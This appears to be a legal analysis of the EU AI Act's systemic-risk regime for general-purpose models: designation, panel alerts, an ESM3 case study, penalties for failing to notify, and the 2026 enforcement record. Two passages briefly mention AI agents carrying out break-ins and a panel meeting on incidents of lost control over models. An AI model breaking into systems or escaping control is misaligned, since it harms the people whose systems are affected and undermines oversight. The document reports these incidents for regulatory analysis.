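The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk even if it was trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. Article 51(1)(b) allows this if the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities. Under Article 52(4), the Commission can act on its own initiative (ex officio) or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, and it must use the criteria in Annex XIII. According to Recital 111, the Commission decides on individual models based on an overall assessment of these criteria, so a model probably doesn't have to score highly on all of them.

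To designate a model, the Commission has to make the case for systemic risk itself, whereas a provider above the compute threshold has to rebut the presumption. The duties also start later under designation, because the Commission says in the Guidelines that a provider must comply from the moment it learns of the designation. The provider therefore isn't liable for the months before.

The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it cannot designate a model that can do only a narrow set of tasks, however dangerous that model is.

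### How an alert works

Article 90 lets the scientific panel alert the AI Office when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a point of contact at the provider.

Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk, so an alert based merely on the panel's suspicion that a model matches the leading ones is not a listed basis for designation. This hardly matters in practice, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative and use the alert as evidence.

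*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for the panel's alerts. Members can start preparing an alert at any time, but issuing one takes a simple majority of the whole panel, which is 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface and can later correct or withdraw it.

Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93, which let it request information, evaluate the model and request that the provider take measures. It can ask for more information about the alert, which postpones the start of the two weeks. If it decides not to use these powers, it closes the alert. Before taking any measure, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.

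The two-week limit applies to the decision to investigate. Neither the Act nor the implementing rules set a deadline for designation, and the Commission "may" designate a model, so even a convincing alert does not oblige it to.

The panel may struggle to gather evidence that a provider keeps secret. It can ask the Commission to demand information from the provider, but only through a member appointed as rapporteur (the person leading a task) and with the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information. The AI Office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. Members are paid only for work the AI Office requests, so those who draft an alert on their own initiative apparently do it unpaid.

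### Who sits on the panel

The European Commission announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. They can't work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish declarations of interest. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and no country in that group can have more than three.

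The European Commission lists the members, most of them academics, on its website. They include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Marius Hobbhahn and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who were lead authors on the Joint Research Centre studies on high-impact capabilities and on modified models. The members have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of models and about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. The Commission has not said that the meeting led to an alert, and no qualified alert appears to be public.

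### The Annex XIII criteria

Recital 111 gives examples of the criteria: the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, input and output modalities (such as text or images), autonomy, scalability and access to tools. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) also lists the number of parameters. A provider worried about designation should work from the annex, which has the full list and the exact wording, including any figure attached to user numbers.

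| Criterion | What the Commission could measure | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Total parameters, and those active for each token | The provider; anyone, if the weights are public |
| Quality or size of the training data | Tokens, repeated passes, sources and filtering | The provider |
| Input and output modalities | What the model accepts and produces | Anyone with access to the model |
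| Autonomy and scalability | How long a task the model can finish alone, and how many copies can work at once | The provider and independent testers |
| Access to tools | Whether the model can run code, search the web or control other software | The provider, and companies that build products on the model |
| Business users | Companies registered to use the model | The provider and cloud resellers |
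| End users | People registered to use it | The provider, and companies that build products on the model |

Parameter count and dataset size are easy to measure but are weak evidence of a model's capabilities on their own. A mixture-of-experts model may have twenty times as many parameters as it uses for any one token, and a large dataset may be of poor quality. The Commission would need to combine these numbers with test results.

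A model's autonomy and tools may matter more. The European Commission says in its frequently asked questions that they "can be decisive" in a designation. But they depend partly on the product rather than the model, since a company that builds an agent chooses which tools to connect. The same model could be a plain chatbot in one product and operate a company's servers in another. The Commission would have to decide whether to judge the model by what its provider offers or by what customers can reasonably be expected to do with it. The second test is better, because Article 3(65) refers to reasonably foreseeable effects.

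The provider holds most of the useful data, and the Commission can demand it under Article 91. Information about how customers use the model is harder to get because Article 91 requests go to the provider.

### Measuring reach

The number of users matters because some harms grow with use. If a model slightly favours one group of applicants when it summarises CVs, the effect is small if one company uses it but considerable if half the employers in a country do. Recital 111 accordingly treats a significant impact on the internal market "due to its reach" as an alternative to high capability.

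*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. It proposes measuring access through both user interfaces and APIs, and requiring providers to report figures once use of their model passes certain thresholds. It presents this as a way to cover widely used models, including those not at the frontier, without asking much of most providers.

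Counting people can give a very different result from counting business users. Suppose one provider has 300 business users, including a bank whose app serves two million people, and another has 15,000, mostly small firms where about ten people use the model. The first provider reaches far more people, even though the second has fifty times as many business users.

The provider may not know either figure exactly. A company that sells API access sees requests from the bank's servers, not from the bank's two million customers, and someone who uses three apps built on the same model may be counted three times. If the provider has published the weights, it can't count users at all. Downloads are a poor substitute, because one company may download a model once and serve millions of people, while automated software may download it thousands of times without anyone using it.

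A designation based on reach alone would also face a legal objection. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which a widely used but ordinary model lacks. Its provider could argue that the model therefore can't present a systemic risk, so the Commission can't designate it. The Commission could answer that Article 51(1)(b) covers models with equivalent capabilities "or an impact", and that those words would have no effect if high-impact capabilities were always required.

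The Commission's answer is more convincing on whether it can designate the model, but it doesn't cover what the provider must then do. The Article 55 duties concern systemic risks, so if bias in an ordinary model doesn't meet the definition of systemic risk, the provider could comply with very little work. The Commission could avoid this by reading the definition more broadly for models designated because of their reach, though the wording doesn't easily support that.

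### Testing the case for ESM3

ESM3 is a family of protein-design models developed by the American company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, three-dimensional structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Act should cover such models because they could help someone make a biological weapon. It concludes that the Act does not meaningfully cover ESM3 at present, and suggests designation as one remedy.

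The argument is that ESM3 makes biological attacks easier, could count as a general-purpose model, and has features listed in Annex XIII, so the Commission could designate it even though its training computation is below the threshold.

Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. They use a risk model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson in which making several steps easier raises the chance of completing them all. Nelson now sits on the scientific panel.

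A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an attacker's chance of completing each of the four steps rises by a fifth, for instance from 50% to 60%, and the steps are independent. The chance of completing all seven then rises by a factor of 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, whatever the chances at the other three. But if one of those three is nearly impossible, such as releasing the agent effectively, the overall chance is still tiny after doubling.

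The calculation depends on ESM3 improving the odds at each step, and the evidence for that is thin. Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on the model's documentation and their own judgement, and did no experiments. They acknowledge that the method gives too little weight to practical barriers, such as obtaining materials and a laboratory. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. The calculation may justify an investigation, but a designation would need stronger evidence.

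The hardest step is determining whether ESM3 is general-purpose. It can easily be built into other products, as Article 3(63) requires, but the Act does not specify whether a model can have "significant generality" within one field. ESM3 can generate new proteins, predict their structure, find sequences that fold into a given shape and label their functions. This range of tasks is wide for protein science but narrow compared with a chatbot's.

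Recital 98's mark of a billion parameters supports counting ESM3 as a general-purpose AI model, since even its smallest version has 1.4 billion. But a literal reading of the recital would also cover a large weather model trained by self-supervision (learning to predict hidden parts of the data), which the Commission excludes.

The Guidelines, however, suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose AI model, because it generates proteins and not the language, images or video that their indicative criterion requires. Qureshi and colleagues also think it closely matches the Commission's out-of-scope example of a model for "physical systems". But that example excludes a model only if it can perform just a narrow set of tasks, and whether ESM3 is that limited is disputed.

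Qureshi and colleagues give little attention to the Guidelines' exception for models that fail the criterion but are still general. The Commission could apply this exception to ESM3 without changing the Guidelines, but it would have to explain why fluency across protein biology is enough to make a model general, since it justified the language criterion by the breadth of ability that language brings.

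Qureshi and colleagues note that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as an example of a specific type of input or output. They reasonably infer that the legislature was thinking of biological risks. But the example does not show that a specialised protein model is general-purpose, because the Commission considers the annex only after deciding that a model is general-purpose. The example could equally refer to a chatbot that also reads and writes genetic sequences.

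ESM3 has been described as state of the art in protein design, but Article 51(1)(b) requires equivalence to high-impact capabilities, and ESM3 is far behind the most advanced general-purpose models at writing, programming and reasoning. The Commission would do better to rely on the model's impact, meaning its foreseeable effect on public health and security. The weak evidence that ESM3 is dangerous would then matter even more.

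Qureshi and colleagues say that EvolutionaryScale trained the smallest ESM3 with 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP on 771 billion tokens. These numbers are inconsistent. One pass over the data takes 6 × P × D FLOP, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Dividing 1.07 × 10^24 by that product gives the implied number of passes.

| Version | Access | FLOP for one pass | Passes needed to reach 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP |
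|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | Weights are public | 6.5 × 10^21 | 165 |
| 7 billion parameters | API only | 3.2 × 10^22 | 33 |
| 98 billion parameters | API only | 4.5 × 10^23 | 2.4 |

The figure is almost certainly for the largest version. The smallest would have needed more than 15 passes to exceed 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's criterion for general-purpose models, so it may be below that criterion. The paper claims it is ten times above.

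The public version of EvolutionaryScale's model worries Qureshi and colleagues most, because anyone can run it without supervision, but it is small and may have used little computation. The largest version is a stronger candidate for designation because of its size and ability, but users can reach it only through an API with safety filters. If EvolutionaryScale trained the versions in separate large runs, the Commission would probably have to treat them as separate models and justify designating each one.

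Designation would also come late for the public version of ESM3. Qureshi and colleagues expect a typical safeguard to be limiting who can use the model, but EvolutionaryScale cannot take back copies that people have downloaded. The company would also seem to have until August 2027 to comply, because it released ESM3 in 2024. Designation would be more useful for the larger versions and their successors.

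The Commission could designate ESM3, but the decision would be easy to challenge in court, chiefly on whether the model is general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues recommend that the Commission also revise the Guidelines, for example by adding a test for models that do many tasks within one field. It would be wiser to revise them before designating ESM3, since otherwise EvolutionaryScale could point out that the Commission's own criterion excludes its model. The test would need careful wording, or it could also cover weather models that make several kinds of forecast.

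They offer two other remedies. The legislature could amend Article 51 to let the Commission designate models that aren't general-purpose, which would solve the problem directly but take a long time. The EU could also add biological models to its export controls on dual-use goods (products with both civilian and military uses), although these controls would do little about misuse inside the EU.

### An efficient language model

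Birch's hypothetical language model, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, can do many things, so nobody would dispute that it is general-purpose. The dispute would instead be about whether it matches the leading models.

Suppose Birch releases the model in March 2027, and independent testers find that it scores about as well as the leading models. The panel issues an alert in April. Within two weeks of receiving the complete alert, the AI Office decides to investigate and asks Birch for the model's parameter count, test results and user numbers, and a description of its training data. The office also runs its own tests on the model.

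The capability tests should carry the most weight. Birch's parameter count and amount of data would probably be modest, because its advantage is efficiency, and they should not count much against a designation when there is direct evidence of ability. The 10^25 FLOP presumption doesn't imply that models below the threshold lack high-impact capabilities, even if the provider argues that the legislature chose that level as the point where concern begins.

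Birch would have a better argument against designation if its model matched the leading models only on question-and-answer tests. Leading models can also work through long tasks with tools, and the Commission says that autonomy can be decisive. If Birch's model scored 88% on science questions against the leaders' 90%, but completed 15% of long software tasks against their 60%, the Commission would struggle to call the models equivalent. It should therefore test both question answering and long tasks before deciding.

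Birch should also get a chance to respond to a draft decision. The Guidelines describe this step only for providers that contest the presumption, but the right to be heard in Article 41 of the EU Charter covers any individual decision that would harm the person concerned.

Speed matters because the most advanced models keep improving. If the Commission took until December to decide, new models might have surpassed Birch's. The EU courts normally judge a decision on the facts at the time the Commission took it, so Birch could argue that its model was no longer equivalent to the most advanced ones. A slow investigation could therefore leave the Commission unable to designate the model, unless it relied on the model's impact.

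If the Commission acts, it should use Article 52(4) rather than its separate power over providers that fail to notify, because it has told companies below 10^25 FLOP that it does not expect them to notify. Birch's duties would then start when the company learned of the decision.

### Asking for a reassessment

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Article 52(4) can request a reassessment once six months have passed. Article 52(5) requires the request to contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but can choose whether to reassess the model. If it does so and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

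| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2027 | The Commission designates Birch's model, and the duties begin |
| Mid-August 2027 | Birch's time to challenge the decision in court runs out |
| 1 December 2027 | Birch can first request a reassessment |
| 1 February 2028 | The Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation |
| 1 August 2028 | Birch can request another reassessment |

The court deadline falls well before the first reassessment. A provider that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start must sue, because evidence that existed at the time of the decision is not a new reason for one. If Birch finds an error in the Commission's tests in October 2027, it has missed the court deadline, and the Commission could say that the error is not new. Birch could reply that its discovery of the error is new, but the text refers to reasons that "have arisen", which suggests that the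 facts must have changed.

Being overtaken by newer models should count as a new reason, since the Commission expects the level of high-impact capabilities to rise. Losing most of a model's business users should also count if the designation was based on reach. Being overtaken is a weaker reason if the designation was based on a specific danger. For example, if a protein model could help design a pathogen in 2027, better models in 2028 would not make it safer.

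Article 52(5) sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a reassessment request, and the Guidelines do not suspend the duties while it considers one. The Article also does not specify how long a provider must wait if the Commission declines to reassess. On a literal reading, the second six-month wait applies only after a reassessment, so the provider could submit a new request immediately.

Birch would lose the benefit of this remedy if it trained the model past 10^25 FLOP, because the presumption would then apply even if the Commission had just withdrawn the designation.

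### The public list

Article 52(6) requires a list of models with systemic risk, which would include designated models. The Commission has apparently not published this list yet, and it does not appear to have announced the designation of any model.

A public list matters more for designated models than for those above the threshold. Outsiders can often estimate whether a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but they cannot tell that the Commission has designated a smaller one. Without a list, companies that build on a designated model would have to learn of its designation from the provider. The Commission could keep the evidence confidential and still publish the model's name, the date of designation and whether it acted because of capabilities or reach. It would also need to remove a model promptly if a reassessment ended its designation.

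## What happens when a provider does not notify

The presumption of systemic risk in Article 51(2) applies to any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, whether or not the Commission knows about the model. A provider that fails to notify therefore has the same duties as one that notified on time, and it has also breached Article 52(1).

### How the AI Office could find out

Developers often release a model card, a document describing a new model. If it gives the number of parameters and training tokens, or the chip hours, the AI Office can estimate the training compute. When developers keep these figures secret, as many do, outside estimates can identify a model far above the threshold, but not one close to it.

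People inside the company know much more about a model's training compute than outsiders, who can only estimate it. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a whistleblower tool that lets engineers, contractors and compliance staff who work with model providers report anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. An engineer who had seen the compute budget could use it to report the figure.

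Companies that build products on a model have a separate complaints channel, but it covers Articles 53 to 55 and not the duty to notify in Article 52. A company that suspects a model is unreported could still complain that its provider has not done the safety work in Article 55, which would raise the question of whether the provider should have notified. The AI Office's general complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, and people who use it must identify themselves. An outside researcher with a good estimate of a model's training compute would do better to write to the AI Office or to a member of the scientific panel, which can issue a qualified alert.

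### The Commission's powers

The Commission would normally start with a request for information under Article 91. According to Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. It can cover anything needed to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55. Whether Article 55 applies depends on the model's training compute, so the AI Office can ask for the total and the records behind it. The provider may already have the figure, because Annex XI requires the technical documentation for a general-purpose model to include the computation used to train it.

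If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand access to the weights, the source code and the servers that host the model. This access can match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. But an evaluation can't recover the training compute, because evaluators can learn from the weights how many parameters a model has, but not how many tokens it processed during training. Testing would help mainly if the provider claimed that its model was far behind the leading ones.

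As adopted in 2024, Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised serious concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The first of these powers does not cover the duty to notify. The Commission could still restrict an unreported model that proved dangerous, but restricting one only because its provider had missed the notification deadline would probably be disproportionate.

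In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs a prima facie finding of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A missed notification could be the infringement, but the Commission would also have to show the risk.

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and there are four grounds:

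- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act
- ignoring a request for information, or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- refusing access to a model for an evaluation.

The Commission confirms in the Guidelines that the first ground covers a failure to notify. A provider that then gave a false compute figure would also fall under the second ground.

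| Power | Use against a pure failure to notify |
|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Strong, because it can obtain the compute figure |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Limited, because it tests capability and can't count training operations |
| Requested measures (Article 93) | Weak, unless the model also presents a serious risk |
| Fine (Article 101) | Strong, if the provider was at least negligent |
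| Designation (Article 52(1)) | Strong, because the Act provides it for this case |

### Designation for failure to notify

If a provider should have notified the Commission of a model with systemic risk but did not, Article 52(1) lets the Commission designate the model. According to the Commission's Guidelines, the provider's duties apply from when the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a), so the decision only confirms duties that the provider already had. Otherwise, a provider could postpone its duties by not notifying the Commission. Under Article 52(4), by contrast, the duties start only when the provider learns of the designation.

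A provider that the Commission designates for failing to notify also loses two ways to contest the classification. It has missed the chance to present its arguments with the notification, and it can't request a reassessment, which is available only for models designated under Article 52(4). It still has the right to be heard before the decision and can go to court afterwards. A company like Rowan, whose weak model had a good chance of losing the systemic-risk classification, would therefore hurt its own case by not notifying. Notifying late, with the arguments attached, is much better than waiting for the Commission to act.

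### A worked case: nine months late

Suppose a company called Aspen commits enough chips for a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, starts the run immediately and does not notify the European Commission.

| Date | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | Aspen commits the chips and starts training | The two-week notification period begins |
| 15 September 2026 | Aspen has not notified | Aspen is in breach of Article 52(1) |
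| 15 October 2026 | The model passes 10^25 FLOP | On the Commission's reading, the Article 55 duties begin |
| 15 January 2027 | Aspen releases the model in the EU | The model is on the Union market |
| March 2027 | An engineer uses the whistleblower tool, and the AI Office requests the compute records | Aspen must answer correctly and completely |
| 15 June 2027 | The Commission designates the model | The decision confirms duties that began on 15 October |

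By the time of the decision, Aspen is nine months late in notifying and has ignored its systemic-risk duties for eight months. Under Article 52(4), those duties would have begun only on 15 June. Aspen could argue that they began on 15 January, because under Recital 97 model providers' duties apply once a model is on the market. Even then, it would have failed to meet them for five months.

One missing notification can lead to several infringements. Aspen should have tested the model adversarially, assessed its systemic risks and protected its weights from theft before the release, and it can't go back and do that work now. If a customer had used the model in a serious cyberattack in April, Aspen should have reported the incident without undue delay. If Aspen had published the weights and wrongly relied on the open-source exemptions, it would also have broken the documentation rules in Article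 53.

Aspen's maximum fine would be €15 million if its turnover were €500 million or less, and 3% of turnover above that. With a turnover of €3 billion, the maximum would be €90 million. Article 101 has no rule on whether each infringement has its own maximum. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

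Aspen would struggle to deny negligence, because it had reserved enough chips to reach twice the threshold. A company would have a much better defence if its documented forecast was 9 × 10^24 FLOP and it notified as soon as its records showed 1.1 × 10^25.

Aspen couldn't simply wait until it was too late for the Commission to act. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and if the conduct is continuing, that period starts only when it ends. A failure to notify is best seen as continuing until the provider notifies or the Commission designates the model, so Aspen's five years would start on 15 June 2027. Any request for information or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

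Some providers should have notified by 16 August 2025, almost a year before the Commission could fine anyone. If such a provider still has not notified, the Commission can fine it for the time since 2 August 2026, but it is unsettled whether the delay before that date can increase the fine. For models that were on the market before August 2025, the full enforcement powers start in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

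### How a fining case would run

The rules on proceedings entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Commission can request information and evaluate a model before it formally opens a case. After opening a case, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons.

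The provider receives the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. As a rule, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom it has named in advance can see the full file. If a downstream company's complaint started the case, the Commission must hear that company before closing it. If the provider appeals a fine, the EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase it.

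Like disputes about classification, designation under Article 52(1) falls outside these rules, and the Commission has published no detailed procedure for it.

### The record from August to December 2026

The Commission first used its powers in the last week of August. Mondaq dates the first requests for information to 29 August, but they probably went out earlier. Mätzler, whose law firm represents model providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, Virkkunen says the Commission had used the powers that week. She announced this on LinkedIn the following weekend.

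One set of requests asked how providers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, whether independent outsiders evaluate the models, and how providers monitor the models' use after release. The other asked companies to explain how they comply with copyright law and to supply the missing summaries of their training data. Those companies had also not joined the AI Office's informal compliance talks. Mondaq counts more than 30 recipients for the second set alone, but Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the Commission counted more than 30 across both sets. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the recipients included Chinese companies and that a request does not establish an infringement.

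None of these accounts mentions a question about notification or training compute. The closest is Mätzler's report that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, so the AI Office must already have decided which recipients had such models, based on notifications or its own estimates. If a provider that had not notified received those questions, that would be a sign that the AI Office thinks its model is above the threshold.

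Mätzler also reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information". Companies don't have to answer a simple request about AI systems, according to Mondaq. But Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring any request under Article 91, so a model provider shouldn't assume from the title that answering is optional.

In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it would not depend on the companies' accounts, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October Virkkunen spoke about the requests at a summit in Dublin. Euronews reported that they were sent to OpenAI and Anthropic because of the summer's break-ins by their AI agents, after the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office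 Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays that report, quotes her as listing security, external evaluation and monitoring. The August safety requests covered the same subjects, so she was probably describing those.

The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October. On 2 December it used the Digital Services Act, rather than the AI Act, to send requests to Google, Apple and Meta about apps that create fake nude images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). By December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have publicly designated a model, opened a fining case or fined a provider under the rules for general-purpose models.

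### Staff

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. More than 30 companies answered the August requests, roughly one for each member of the compliance team.

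The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which Soares says depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* describes the posts as already added, citing the Associated Press. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate models, and it can choose members of the scientific panel without a separate selection procedure.

### Early penalties or dialogue

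Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society organisations urged Virkkunen and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen in a letter to use the new tools "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the regime's credibility depends on the Commission imposing penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wants the AI Office to focus its few staff on the companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

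A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intends to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. This approach has produced some information. According to a Reuters report carried by Financial Express, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the summer's incidents before making them public. Companies that expect a fine may volunteer less information. The Commission also faces political pressure. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act.

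Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects orders to correct problems to outnumber large fines in the first year, as happened under the EU's data protection law.

The case for firmness is strongest for notification. Experts can disagree about whether a company's safety tests are good enough, and discussion helps to settle that, but notifying takes a compute estimate and a description of the method. The AI Office also can't start a dialogue about a model it doesn't know exists. The August requests suggest that the Commission is already firmer with companies that avoid dialogue, because it sent the copyright requests to those that had avoided its informal talks.

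The main risk of a strict policy is that a company that discovers its mistake late will keep it hidden. The Commission could reduce that risk by announcing much lower fines for providers that come forward before it contacts them. Article 101 allows this because the size of a fine depends on the gravity and duration of the infringement. If the Commission followed Touzet's advice to focus on the most capable models, a company like Aspen would probably be a low priority unless someone reported it, so its own decision to come forward would matter more.

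## Changing the threshold by delegated act

Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the 10^25 FLOP threshold by delegated act, without waiting for a new law, so it does not have to deal with every ordinary model above the threshold one at a time. By mid-2025, experts, industry, France and Germany were all pressing the Commission to revise the threshold, but it did not appear to have adopted such an act by December 2026.

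### A duty without a deadline

In the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds, and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The word "shall" creates a duty, but only when a change is necessary, and the Article doesn't specify how outdated a threshold has to be. Since the Commission drafts the act, it is also the first to judge whether a change is necessary. The most natural reading is that the Commission has wide discretion to decide whether the threshold still reflects the state of the art, but must amend it once it concludes that it doesn't.

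Article 52(4) is worded more loosely than Article 51(3). It empowers the Commission to amend the criteria for designating models but doesn't require it to. Article 2(13), which the 2026 amendment added, is stricter. It requires the Commission to adopt certain delegated acts on high-risk systems by 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amendment. The legislature set no such deadline in Article 51(3).

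The lack of a deadline would make the duty harder to enforce. Under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a member state, Parliament or the Council can sue the Commission for failing to act. Sweden won such a case in the General Court in 2015, after the Commission missed a fixed deadline for delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals. A government that sued over the 10^25 figure would instead have to prove that an amendment had become necessary, and judges usually leave the Commission some latitude on technical questions. A company would struggle to bring a case at all, because the treaty gives private parties only a narrow right to challenge a failure to act.

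The Article lists algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as reasons to change the threshold, but nothing in it implies that the number will rise. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more ordinary companies can afford 10^25 FLOP, which supports a higher threshold. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, which supports a lower one.

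The reference to the state of the art also limits the Commission's reasons for changing the threshold. If it raised the number only to spare European companies the cost of compliance, a court could find that it had used the power for the wrong purpose. A delegated act can change only non-essential parts of a law, so the Commission can change the number but probably can't abolish the rule that models that match the most advanced ones belong in the systemic-risk tier. The Article refers to thresholds "listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", which is odd because paragraph 1 contains no figure, only the capability condition and the designation route.

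### From draft to law

Before it adopts a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts designated by the member states. These experts can advise on the act but can't veto it. The Commission normally also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. After adopting the act, it must notify Parliament and the Council at the same time, according to the European Commission's *Article 97*.

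Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The act can enter into force earlier if both tell the Commission that they won't object. Neither can amend the act, so an objection from either one blocks the whole act. Under Article 290 of the treaty, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. France and Germany could not block an act without the support of many other countries.

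Suppose the Commission adopts an act on 1 February 2027 that raises the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. A company called Maple is planning to train a model using 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council |
| 1 March 2027 | Maple commits its chips, and its two-week notification period begins |
| 15 March 2027 | Maple's deadline to notify under the old number |
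| 12 April 2027 | If Maple notified on its deadline and has signed the Code of Practice, its safety framework is due |
| 1 May 2027 | The objection period ends, and the act can enter into force |
| 1 August 2027 | The objection period ends if Parliament or the Council extended it |

The old threshold applies until the act enters into force, so Maple must notify even though the change would release it from the presumption a few weeks later. The April date comes from the Code's safety chapter, under which signatories confirm their framework within four weeks of notifying. Maple might finish the framework just before the presumption stopped applying. The Commission could avoid this by asking Parliament and the Council for an early answer on the act, or by telling companies in Maple's position that it won't pursue them in the meantime.

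The Commission received this power for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the term ends, so by about the start of November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end. Either institution can also revoke the power at any time, but an act already in force would remain valid. To block a new threshold, Parliament would have to object within the three or six months allowed, because revoking the power later would not restore the old number.

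### The separate power over Annex XIII

Article 52(4) lets the Commission use the same procedure to amend Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating individual models, by "specifying and updating" those criteria. If the Commission changes the 10^25 figure, the presumption of systemic risk immediately starts or stops applying to every model between the old number and the new one. Changing the annex doesn't change any company's duties until the Commission designates a model.

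For example, under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission could raise that figure, or add a way of counting people who use a model through other companies' apps. It could also specify how much weight a test of long software tasks should carry, which would help a company like Birch predict whether it faces designation. The Commission could not use Article 52(4) to change the presumption in Article 51(2), because Article 51(2) is outside the annex.

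The difference also helps to identify the "systemic-risk criteria" that the Commission moved down its list of priorities for 2026. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the original news report, refers to the criteria for designating a model, so the item was probably an amendment to Annex XIII. The lower priority of that amendment gives little information about the 10^25 figure.

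### Where the number came from

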